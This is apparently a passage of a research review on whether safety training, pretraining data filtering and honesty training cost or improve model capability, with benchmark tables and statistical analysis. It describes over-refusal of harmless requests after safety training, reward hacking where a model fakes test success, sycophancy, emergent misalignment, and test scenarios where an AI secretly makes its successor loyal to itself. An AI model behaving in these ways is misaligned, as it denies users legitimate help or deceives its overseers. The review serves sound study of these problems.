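| with SFT | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 | 59% |
| with reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, start | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 | 40% |
| with SFT | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 | 51% |
| with reinforcement learning | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 | 58% |

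With reinforcement learning, six of the eight reasoning scores rose, one stayed level and one fell. The average score rose by 1.4 points for the first model and 0.8 for the second. This is the least confounded of the reported gains, because the training contained only harmful requests and no mathematics.

The contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning is weaker than the paper's title suggests. SFT on STAR-1 also did not lower average scores, leaving the first model's unchanged and raising the second's by 0.5 points. SFT on two other datasets, including SafeChain, lowered most scores. The choice of data therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

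Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely the models explore. They measured each model's uncertainty about what to write after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a line of reasoning may change direction. On mathematics problems, SFT reduced this uncertainty from 3.12 to 2.73, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 3.00. They argue that SFT makes a model search too narrowly. But the SFT model did slightly better than the starting model on the same AIME problems, so the lower uncertainty does not seem to have hurt its performance. Preserving exploration would also explain only why scores did not fall, not any improvement.

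The gains may also have had nothing to do with safety. The reward model judged the general quality of responses, so training with it might improve a model's reasoning whatever the requests were about. The right comparison would be reinforcement learning with the same reward model on harmless requests. Similarly, after Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the smallest Qwen3 model, its average reasoning score rose from 45.0 to 45.7, but they rewarded correct formatting as well as safety.

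### Removing the conflict between gradients

Another approach is to correct each training step. For a small step, the tax depends mainly on the inner product of the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r, and reasoning gets worse when it is negative. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, remove this first-order tax by projection. When the two gradients conflict, they replace g_s with

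g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which is the closest direction to g_s that does not conflict with g_r. For example, if g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 2), the inner product is −2 and the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). The step still improves safety, but to first order it no longer affects reasoning. If g_s is (3, 1), the inner product is +2 and the method leaves the gradient alone, so reasoning keeps the benefit, unlike with the stricter remedy in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*.

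The guarantee covers only the first-order part of the tax. The rest grows with the square of the step size and adds up over training. The guarantee also covers only the problems used to calculate g_r. To keep more of the safety gradient, the method picks the reasoning problems that conflict with it least, so the problems that safety training would damage most are the most likely to go unprotected.

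SAVeR² combines projection with reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o grades how safely the model reasons and answers. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average on a set of safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8. On five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the average rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for the one with 14 billion. The same team also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

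The paper defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or as zero if performance improves, so this measure cannot detect a gain.

The two rises in the averages are not good evidence of a negative tax anyway, because SAVeR² also trains the models on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. Showing that safety training caused a gain would require comparing SAVeR² with a model trained on the reasoning problems alone. Leaving out these problems lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score from 93.1 to 90.6, and leaving out the projection and problem selection had the same effect. Even with both safeguards, training lowered this model's score on a programming test from 39.8 to 33.7.

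### Are the gains larger than chance?

A model that gets a share p of n problems right in a single run has a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

One year's AIME has 30 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points. Averaging k runs of the test divides both figures by √k.

This formula gives an upper limit on the noise from repeating a test on the same problems. The actual noise is lower if the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others. The table applies the formula to some AIME 2024 results. Jia and colleagues do not report their number of runs, but their scores, given to two decimal places, are consistent with 64 runs of each problem.

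| Safety training and model | Change in AIME 2024 score | Runs | Standard error of the change (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | −26.7 | 1 | 10.9 |
| SafeChain data, s1.1-32B | −10.0 | 1 | 12.2 |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek 14B | +3.3 | 1 | 12.0 |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 4B | +5.8 | 8 | 4.2 |
| ThinkSafe, DeepSeek 1.5B | +11.7 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek 7B | +3.2 | 64 | 1.6 |

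The SAVeR² gain on AIME came from solving one extra problem. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter model's overall average would have fallen slightly instead of rising. Most of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's improvement came from 11 more correct answers on a programming test with 164 problems, which could also be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain data lowered the average score by 7.1 points, but this loss is uncertain because its standard error is up to 4.5 points, mostly due to AIME. The 4.2-point drop on the much larger MATH500 is better evidence of a loss, as are the drops in seven of Lee and colleagues' nine models. DirectRefusal lowered the MATH500 score by 43 points, a drop too large to leave the same doubt.

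The gains that Jia and colleagues report are unlikely to be due to chance in the test runs. Averaged over both models and both years of the AIME, the improvement was 2.3 points, with a standard error of at most 0.8. The gain for the smallest DeepSeek model with ThinkSafe is also nearly three standard errors, but it is the largest of nine results, and some large result was likely to occur by chance. Sixty-four runs give a precise score on 30 particular problems, but a model might do better on those problems without being better at mathematics in general. Repeating the test also doesn't measure differences between training runs, and there are hints of such differences in the two experiments by Xie and colleagues.

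Limits on response length can also distort these scores, because a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit. Training that shortened the working could then raise a score without improving the reasoning. Jia and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both allowed about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is plenty, but Xie and colleagues allowed only 5,000. On one test of general knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the 57.4% of the ordinary chat model of the same size, so it may often have reached the limit before answering.

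This makes one small gain in their paper hard to interpret. When they trained only a small set of added parameters on rewritten DirectRefusal data, average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. Most of the increase came from ten more correct answers on GPQA, a difference of about one standard error.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training commonly makes models refuse harmless questions. Reasoning benchmarks do not detect this problem because they contain almost nothing that a model would refuse. Researchers measure it with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

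Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless questions on one such test, but after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples it refused about half. Xie and colleagues also found that training on only ten examples raised its share of safe responses from 38% to 89%, but caused nearly as many needless refusals as training on the full thousand. The model could apparently already recognise harmful requests and needed very little training to start refusing them, but it needed more to learn which requests to answer. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests, it refused 19% of the harmless questions, compared with 56% after training on ten harmful examples from the same dataset.

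SAVeR² at first raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's rate of needless refusals from 5% to 48%, averaged over three tests. Adding harmless requests to the training, with a reward for answering them, reduced the rate to 22% but also lowered the model's safety score by about three points. Such a model can keep nearly all its mathematical ability and still be much less useful to someone with an innocent question about poisons. ThinkSafe, whose training data include the model's ordinary answers to harmless requests, did better. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 2.8% of the harmless questions on one test, up from 0.8%.

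## Choosing what a model reads before fine-tuning

Training a model to refuse leaves most of its dangerous knowledge in place. A developer can also keep documents about dangerous subjects out of the pre-training text, which is the most literal way to restrict what a model can come to believe.

Filtering a language model's training text leaves the same number of parameters to set and fewer examples to set them with. Ignoring a clue can help a forecaster by leaving fewer quantities to estimate, so that argument does not directly apply to filtering. If filtering improves the model's other abilities, the gain must have another source, such as the training time no longer spent on the removed subject.

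### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text on biology relevant to biological weapons. They identified this text using a list of 6,178 technical terms. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. Their weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and approved about half for training. They repeated some documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

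The researchers measured the targeted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25% on it, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the options together. Chance on that version is also 25%.

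| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, without guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
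| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strong filter lowered the general average by half a point, mostly because of a lower MMLU score. Some of that loss may come from MMLU's questions on virology and other biology.

The weak filter raised the average by 1.8 points, but 1.7 of those points came from Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story. There is no obvious reason why knowing less about viruses should help with that. In the final stage, the researchers also replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, so removing dangerous text was not the only change to what the model read. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering did not damage unrelated abilities.

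In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same approach on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples for each.

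Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

In both experiments the researchers replaced the text they removed, either by repeating other documents or by drawing on a larger pool. A developer who had already used all the good text available could not replace the removed text so easily, so filtering might reduce the model's performance more than these results suggest.

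Any unintended harm from filtering is likely to appear first in closely related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering out individual medical tokens slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it also harmed performance in biology less than removing whole documents did.

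### When leaving text out could help

Developers already filter web text for quality, on the assumption that bad text makes models worse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, using samples of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. On the smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens, a model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than with none. Models with 330 million parameters or more predicted text best when trained on the unfiltered sample, but only after long training.

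The paper explains this with a simple network that can learn only a limited number of patterns. Training picks the patterns that reduce the total error most. Suppose the useful text contains two patterns, which reduce the error by 4 and by 1, and the junk contains one that reduces it by 9. A network with room for two patterns learns the junk pattern and the larger useful one, which leaves an avoidable error of 1 on useful text. Filtering out the junk lets the same network learn both useful patterns. A network with room for three learns all of them even without the filter, so filtering doesn't help it.

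Filtering can therefore help a learner that is short of capacity or training time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text selected by a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so quality filters may remain useful for some time. Documents about dangerous biology, however, are often well written and informative, so removing them saves capacity but also deprives the model of whatever else they teach.

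A safety filter did produce a gain in models trained on proteins instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data to make the models less useful for designing pathogens. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and learned to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences.

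Filtering made no practical difference on this task for non-viral proteins. A test on 3,000 sequences ruled out a change of more than 0.02 nats (a unit of prediction error), while the loss on viral proteins was around 0.4 nats for the model with 650 million parameters. Predictions of how mutations affect non-viral proteins also stayed about the same. But filtering improved predictions of which parts of a non-viral protein touch when it folds, by 0.73 percentage points for the 650-million-parameter model and 0.60 for the largest. If filtering had no real effect, differences this consistent across proteins would occur less than once in ten million tests.

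Maiwald and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data spent more of those steps on non-viral proteins, which could explain their improvement. But the statistical test only accounts for variation between proteins, so another pair of training runs might give a different result. The improvement is also small compared with the 2.8 points that the largest model lost on viral proteins.

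### Toxic text that makes later training easier

Filtering out insults and hate speech has worked less well. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that this filtering made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues instead added toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on clean web pages plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of clean text constant, varied the posts from 0% to 25% of the total, and trained two models on each mixture.

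They expected this to help because of how networks represent concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. A network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

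entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two directions, each scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, the average entanglement cannot be lower than 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as they became more common.

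Suppressing an entangled concept also affects the concepts it overlaps with. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts them 0.8 units along the harmless direction. With an overlap of 0.3, the shift is only 0.3 units. On this account, a model that has read very little toxic text has a poorly separated concept of toxicity, so suppressing that concept damages other abilities.

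The researchers tested this by steering, which means shifting a model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. The table compares models trained on clean text with models trained on a mixture containing 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is the average score, out of 100, of the models' continuations of provocative prompts, and error is the models' error in predicting ordinary web text.

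| Steering | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: error | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Reducing toxicity to about 20 added 0.12 to the error of the model trained on clean text, but only 0.03 to the error of the model whose pre-training text included 4chan posts. At a toxicity of about 14, this advantage had nearly disappeared, although it remained large on a second set of prompts. The 4chan posts also improved detoxification by training on comparisons between answers, but helped SFT only slightly.

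Adding 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. At equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% without the posts to 32.8% when they made up 20% of the text, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. The average of eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. Any gain came from including text that a safety restriction would exclude.

Ignorance of toxicity can cause trouble, while ignorance of virology seems harmless. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of documents.

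Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Surprisingly, models whose training text had a placeholder for each medical token refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford give a related explanation, that these models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would not work for toxicity, since toxic remarks consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text. The result also depended on the kind of filter. When the filter removed whole medical documents instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

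### Adding text about AI

Adding documents to a model's training data before fine-tuning can act as a soft restriction on its behavior without removing knowledge. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people, and a model that has learned to associate AI with this behavior might act the same way when told that it is an AI.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One read ordinary text, and another read text with most discussion of AI removed, about 9% of the documents. The other two read ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's. All four models were then given 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action.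 In one scenario, an AI can make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered about two thirds of the scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| With added good conduct | 9% | 6% |

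Part of the difference remained after all four models received the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. When the models were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

Models trained with the added text lost some capability. Across seven benchmarks, the fine-tuned models averaged 49% with ordinary text, 48% with text that left out discussion of AI, 45% with text depicting good conduct added throughout, and 47% when it was added only near the end of pre-training. When it was added throughout, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, but the ability to follow precise instructions did not change. Tice and colleagues point out that the developers of the ordinary text had tuned it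 to several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. At this stage, one version trained on 230,000 documents about good conduct and a second on the same number about bad conduct, while a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, which could have confounded the comparison.

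The three versions did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond science questions or CodeForces programming problems. But the documents also had little lasting effect on conduct. The version trained on documents about good conduct did best on the original scenarios, as expected, but all three averaged about the same on realistic tasks in which they acted as agents. An intervention that barely changes a model's behavior is unlikely to change its capabilities much either.

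### Which studies could have found a gain

A study that finds no measurable loss in performance could have missed a small gain if its tests were imprecise. If two models attempt each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions once and get about 80% right, their scores have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI published neither the scores nor the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had a better chance of detecting a small gain because they used MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, enough to reveal a difference of a little over one point between two models. They found no clear gain in general knowledge.

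The small losses in performance are also hard to interpret because results can vary by chance between training runs. The 11-point drop on easy science questions is too large to be due to the choice of questions, but it could partly reflect this variation, which Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to measure. The same problem affects the half-point loss and the 1.8-point gain in *Deep Ignorance*.

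Of the studies here, only the protein study combined a safety filter with tests precise enough to detect a half-point difference. It found a gain on one of three tasks. Li and colleagues trained only two models on each mixture, too few to establish a difference of 1.6 points on MMLU.

Detecting a one-point gain in a language model would take many more runs. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing that to half a point takes eight runs with the filter and eight without. Tice and colleagues report 20,000 GPU-hours per run, so the 16 runs would take 320,000 GPU-hours.

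## Training for honesty and good conduct

In OpenAI's midtraining test, training a model on text about well-behaved AI systems barely changed its behavior. Three months later, the company reported much larger effects from rewarding good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe the method in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026).

### Rewarding beneficial traits

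They used a language model to write realistic conversations, each of which tests one of fifteen traits in one of twelve subjects, such as medicine, law or engineering. The traits include truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). Each conversation has its own marking criteria. In one conversation, a user asks whether a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier really exists, and a good answer withdraws the claim without inventing new sources. The scenarios involve uncertainty or conflicting interests, so neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal is enough.

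The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. The baseline model used only standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations, so its scores would reflect any ability lost by skipping some of the ordinary training.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI products, which makes it less likely that the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. It did better on 14 of those, but the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

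Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured general capability.

| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

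The alignment tax is negative on all four tests, and clearly negative on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro. Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that the training did not reduce capability, and there are good reasons not to claim more. The confidence intervals seem to cover variation in the test results but not variation between training runs. Some of the conversations were about science, mathematics and engineering, and may have given the model useful practice. Some of the traits are also hardly safety constraints. "Dense usefulness", for example, means packing practical value into a short answer, which a developer with no interest in safety would also want.

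The researchers trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The better conduct therefore came from the reward and not from the conversations alone. The paper gives no capability scores for the third model, so the conversations alone might still explain the gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro.

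If the reward did cause those gains, it may have done so by discouraging cheating. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to fake success, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. A model with that habit may try similar shortcuts on real tasks, where they fail. Honesty training would then help by ruling out shortcuts that only appear to work. The paper does not test this explanation.

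### Training on one subject

In another experiment, all the conversations in the 5% were about health. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, including several unrelated to medicine. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this spread from health to other subjects surprised them at first and partly inspired the study.

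They also did the reverse, leaving health and science out of the trait conversations. That model still improved on health and mental health evaluations. Because it had no extra training in science, it would have been the natural one to test on GPQA, but the paper reports no capability scores for either of these models.

### Are better health answers a capability?

Better answers to health questions could count as a gain in capability, safety or both. One of the tests, HealthBench, uses physician-written criteria that cover both the quality and the safety of an answer.

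In one of the paper's examples, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) and will be home alone asks only for film recommendations. The baseline model suggests some films, while the trait-trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and advises the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist before it suggests films. A doctor who failed to give that warning would be less competent as well as less safe, so it is reasonable to count the warning as an improvement in both competence and safety.

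Other gains look more like gains in safety alone. On a test of whether the model discourages unhealthy emotional reliance, the score rose from 82.5 to 100, but refusals rose from 7% to 40%. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared answers only on prompts that neither model refused, so refusals do not explain most of the improvement. On one version of HealthBench, though, the gain in that comparison was only 1.8 points.

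Health scores partly measure capability, since even a developer who cared only about capability would want a model to give correct facts and timely warnings. But these scores are weak evidence that safety training improves other abilities, because the training rewarded much of what the physicians' criteria reward. GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are better evidence because they give no credit for caution.

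### When bad conduct spreads

Bad conduct can spread in the same way, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the 2025 paper that introduced the name, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model only on insecure code could make it give badly misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

Jagadeesh and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning two models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. One model had been through trait training, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The two models lost similar amounts on HealthBench, 31 and 35 points, but on general alignment questions the trait-trained model lost 7 points and the other lost 46. Trait training may therefore limit how far bad conduct spreads, but ordinary reinforcement learning might do the same, and this experiment cannot separate their effects.

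A common explanation is that a pre-trained model can imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning changes which one it imitates. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this. It found directions in a model's activations that correspond to toxic characters, and pushing the activations along them made the model behave worse on a wide range of tasks.

A simplified calculation shows how narrow examples could have such a broad effect. Suppose a model gives 99% weight to a careful character, who gives bad advice 1% of the time, and 1% weight to a careless one, who gives bad advice half the time. If fine-tuning worked like a Bayesian update, one piece of bad advice would raise the careless character's weight to 34%, and a second would raise it to 96%. The model would then answer mostly as the careless character, on other topics too. Good advice on an easy question changes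 the weights much less, because both characters often give it. Hard cases, like those in OpenAI's conversations, distinguish the two characters better.

### Learning a skill without the side effects

Emergent misalignment is a problem for developers who want a model to learn something useful from data that might also make it behave worse. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of preventing the bad behavior. Each could use a set of examples of good behavior less than a quarter the size of the main training data.

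In their first experiment, they taught Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice while trying to keep it well behaved on other subjects. In the second, they taught a small model called Gemma to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training data, users proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, agreeing more often with false statements even on questions it answered correctly when they were asked plainly.

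In both experiments, the methods that best preserved good behavior tended to teach less of the new skill. The methods compared as follows.

- Adding about 300 examples of good behavior to the medical data did not help. Giving those examples more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical task.
- A KL penalty that kept the model's responses to the good examples close to the original model's was among the best methods in both experiments.
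- Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, did about as well as the KL penalty in the medical experiment.
- Gradient projection, applied here to the task steps instead of the safety steps, gave the best single result in the mathematics experiment.
- Two methods that restrict changes to a small set of added parameters did poorly.

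The KL penalty may have beaten plain imitation because it uses more information. Imitation trains the model on one answer to each prompt, which it can memorise, while the penalty discourages changes to the probabilities of all possible answers.

The choice of examples mattered too. Examples that corrected false claims about capital cities did little to stop the model agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors, but examples about common divisors worked much better.

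The medical experiment provides little evidence about capability in the usual sense, because the "skill" was giving bad advice, which was almost bound to conflict somewhat with good behavior. The mathematics experiment is more relevant, since finding common divisors doesn't require flattery, but its results varied so much across six training runs that the ranking of methods is uncertain.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's. A trade-off among the best methods tested means that switching from one to another improves one score but lowers the other. An ordinary training run may fall well short of what those methods achieve, in which case a change in the data can improve both scores. Azarbal and colleagues also used much smaller models and far less data on good behavior than OpenAI did.

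### How the scoring rule sets the sign of the cost

Honesty sometimes requires a model to say that it does not know. Whether this restraint looks like a loss of capability depends on how a test treats wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

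In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and SWE-bench, mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimise for such scores teach their models to guess.

OpenAI's post about the paper illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26%, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The table shows how they would score under different penalties.

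| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The more cautious model is 2 points behind if only right answers count. It moves ahead once each wrong answer subtracts more than about 0.04 of a right one, and it leads by 47 points if each wrong answer cancels a right one. Under that last rule, a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both models, so even the more cautious one guesses too often by that standard.

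The two models differ in other ways, so these figures show the effect of the scoring rule but cannot show what honesty training does. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) get closer by changing the behavior of a single model. They ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earned credit.

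| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. If the model kept its other answers unchanged, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right. It overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2% with the same instruction. GPT-5-mini's lower score on ordinary questions therefore came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge.

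Kalai and colleagues also tested a restriction on four stronger models. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained.

| Model | Right, unrestricted | Right, restricted | Right minus wrong, unrestricted | Right minus wrong, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
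| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The restriction lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points in all four models, but raised the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones by 7 to 23 points. Nobody retrained the models, so whether the restriction helped or hurt depends here entirely on the measure.

Abstaining well also takes some skill. The restriction cut the share of questions GPT-5 answered from 93% to 56%. Dropping the same number of answers at random would have left about 30% of all questions answered correctly and 26% incorrectly. GPT-5 instead got 42% right and 14% wrong, because its consistent answers were more reliable. Training a model to abstain more often would improve its score only if it could tell its guesses from its knowledge at least this well.

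Hedging is a poor substitute for abstaining. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that about three quarters of the wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a user could not rely on the wording to spot a guess.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports several of these measures for current models. To calculate its "hallucination rate", it takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and finds the share that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. By this measure, the rate on SimpleQA was 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

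In December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge.

A model with a low hallucination rate is not necessarily the most useful. A program that always abstained would have a rate of zero, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), at 67. It was right on 79% of the questions, so it must have been wrong on about 12%, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would have to be right on about 68% of the questions to match that net score.

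A heavier penalty would change that. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29, while a model that was right on 50% and wrong on 2% would score 32. A model that knew about the penalty might abstain more, but when Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9 in their questions, all four of their models still scored below zero without the consistency check.

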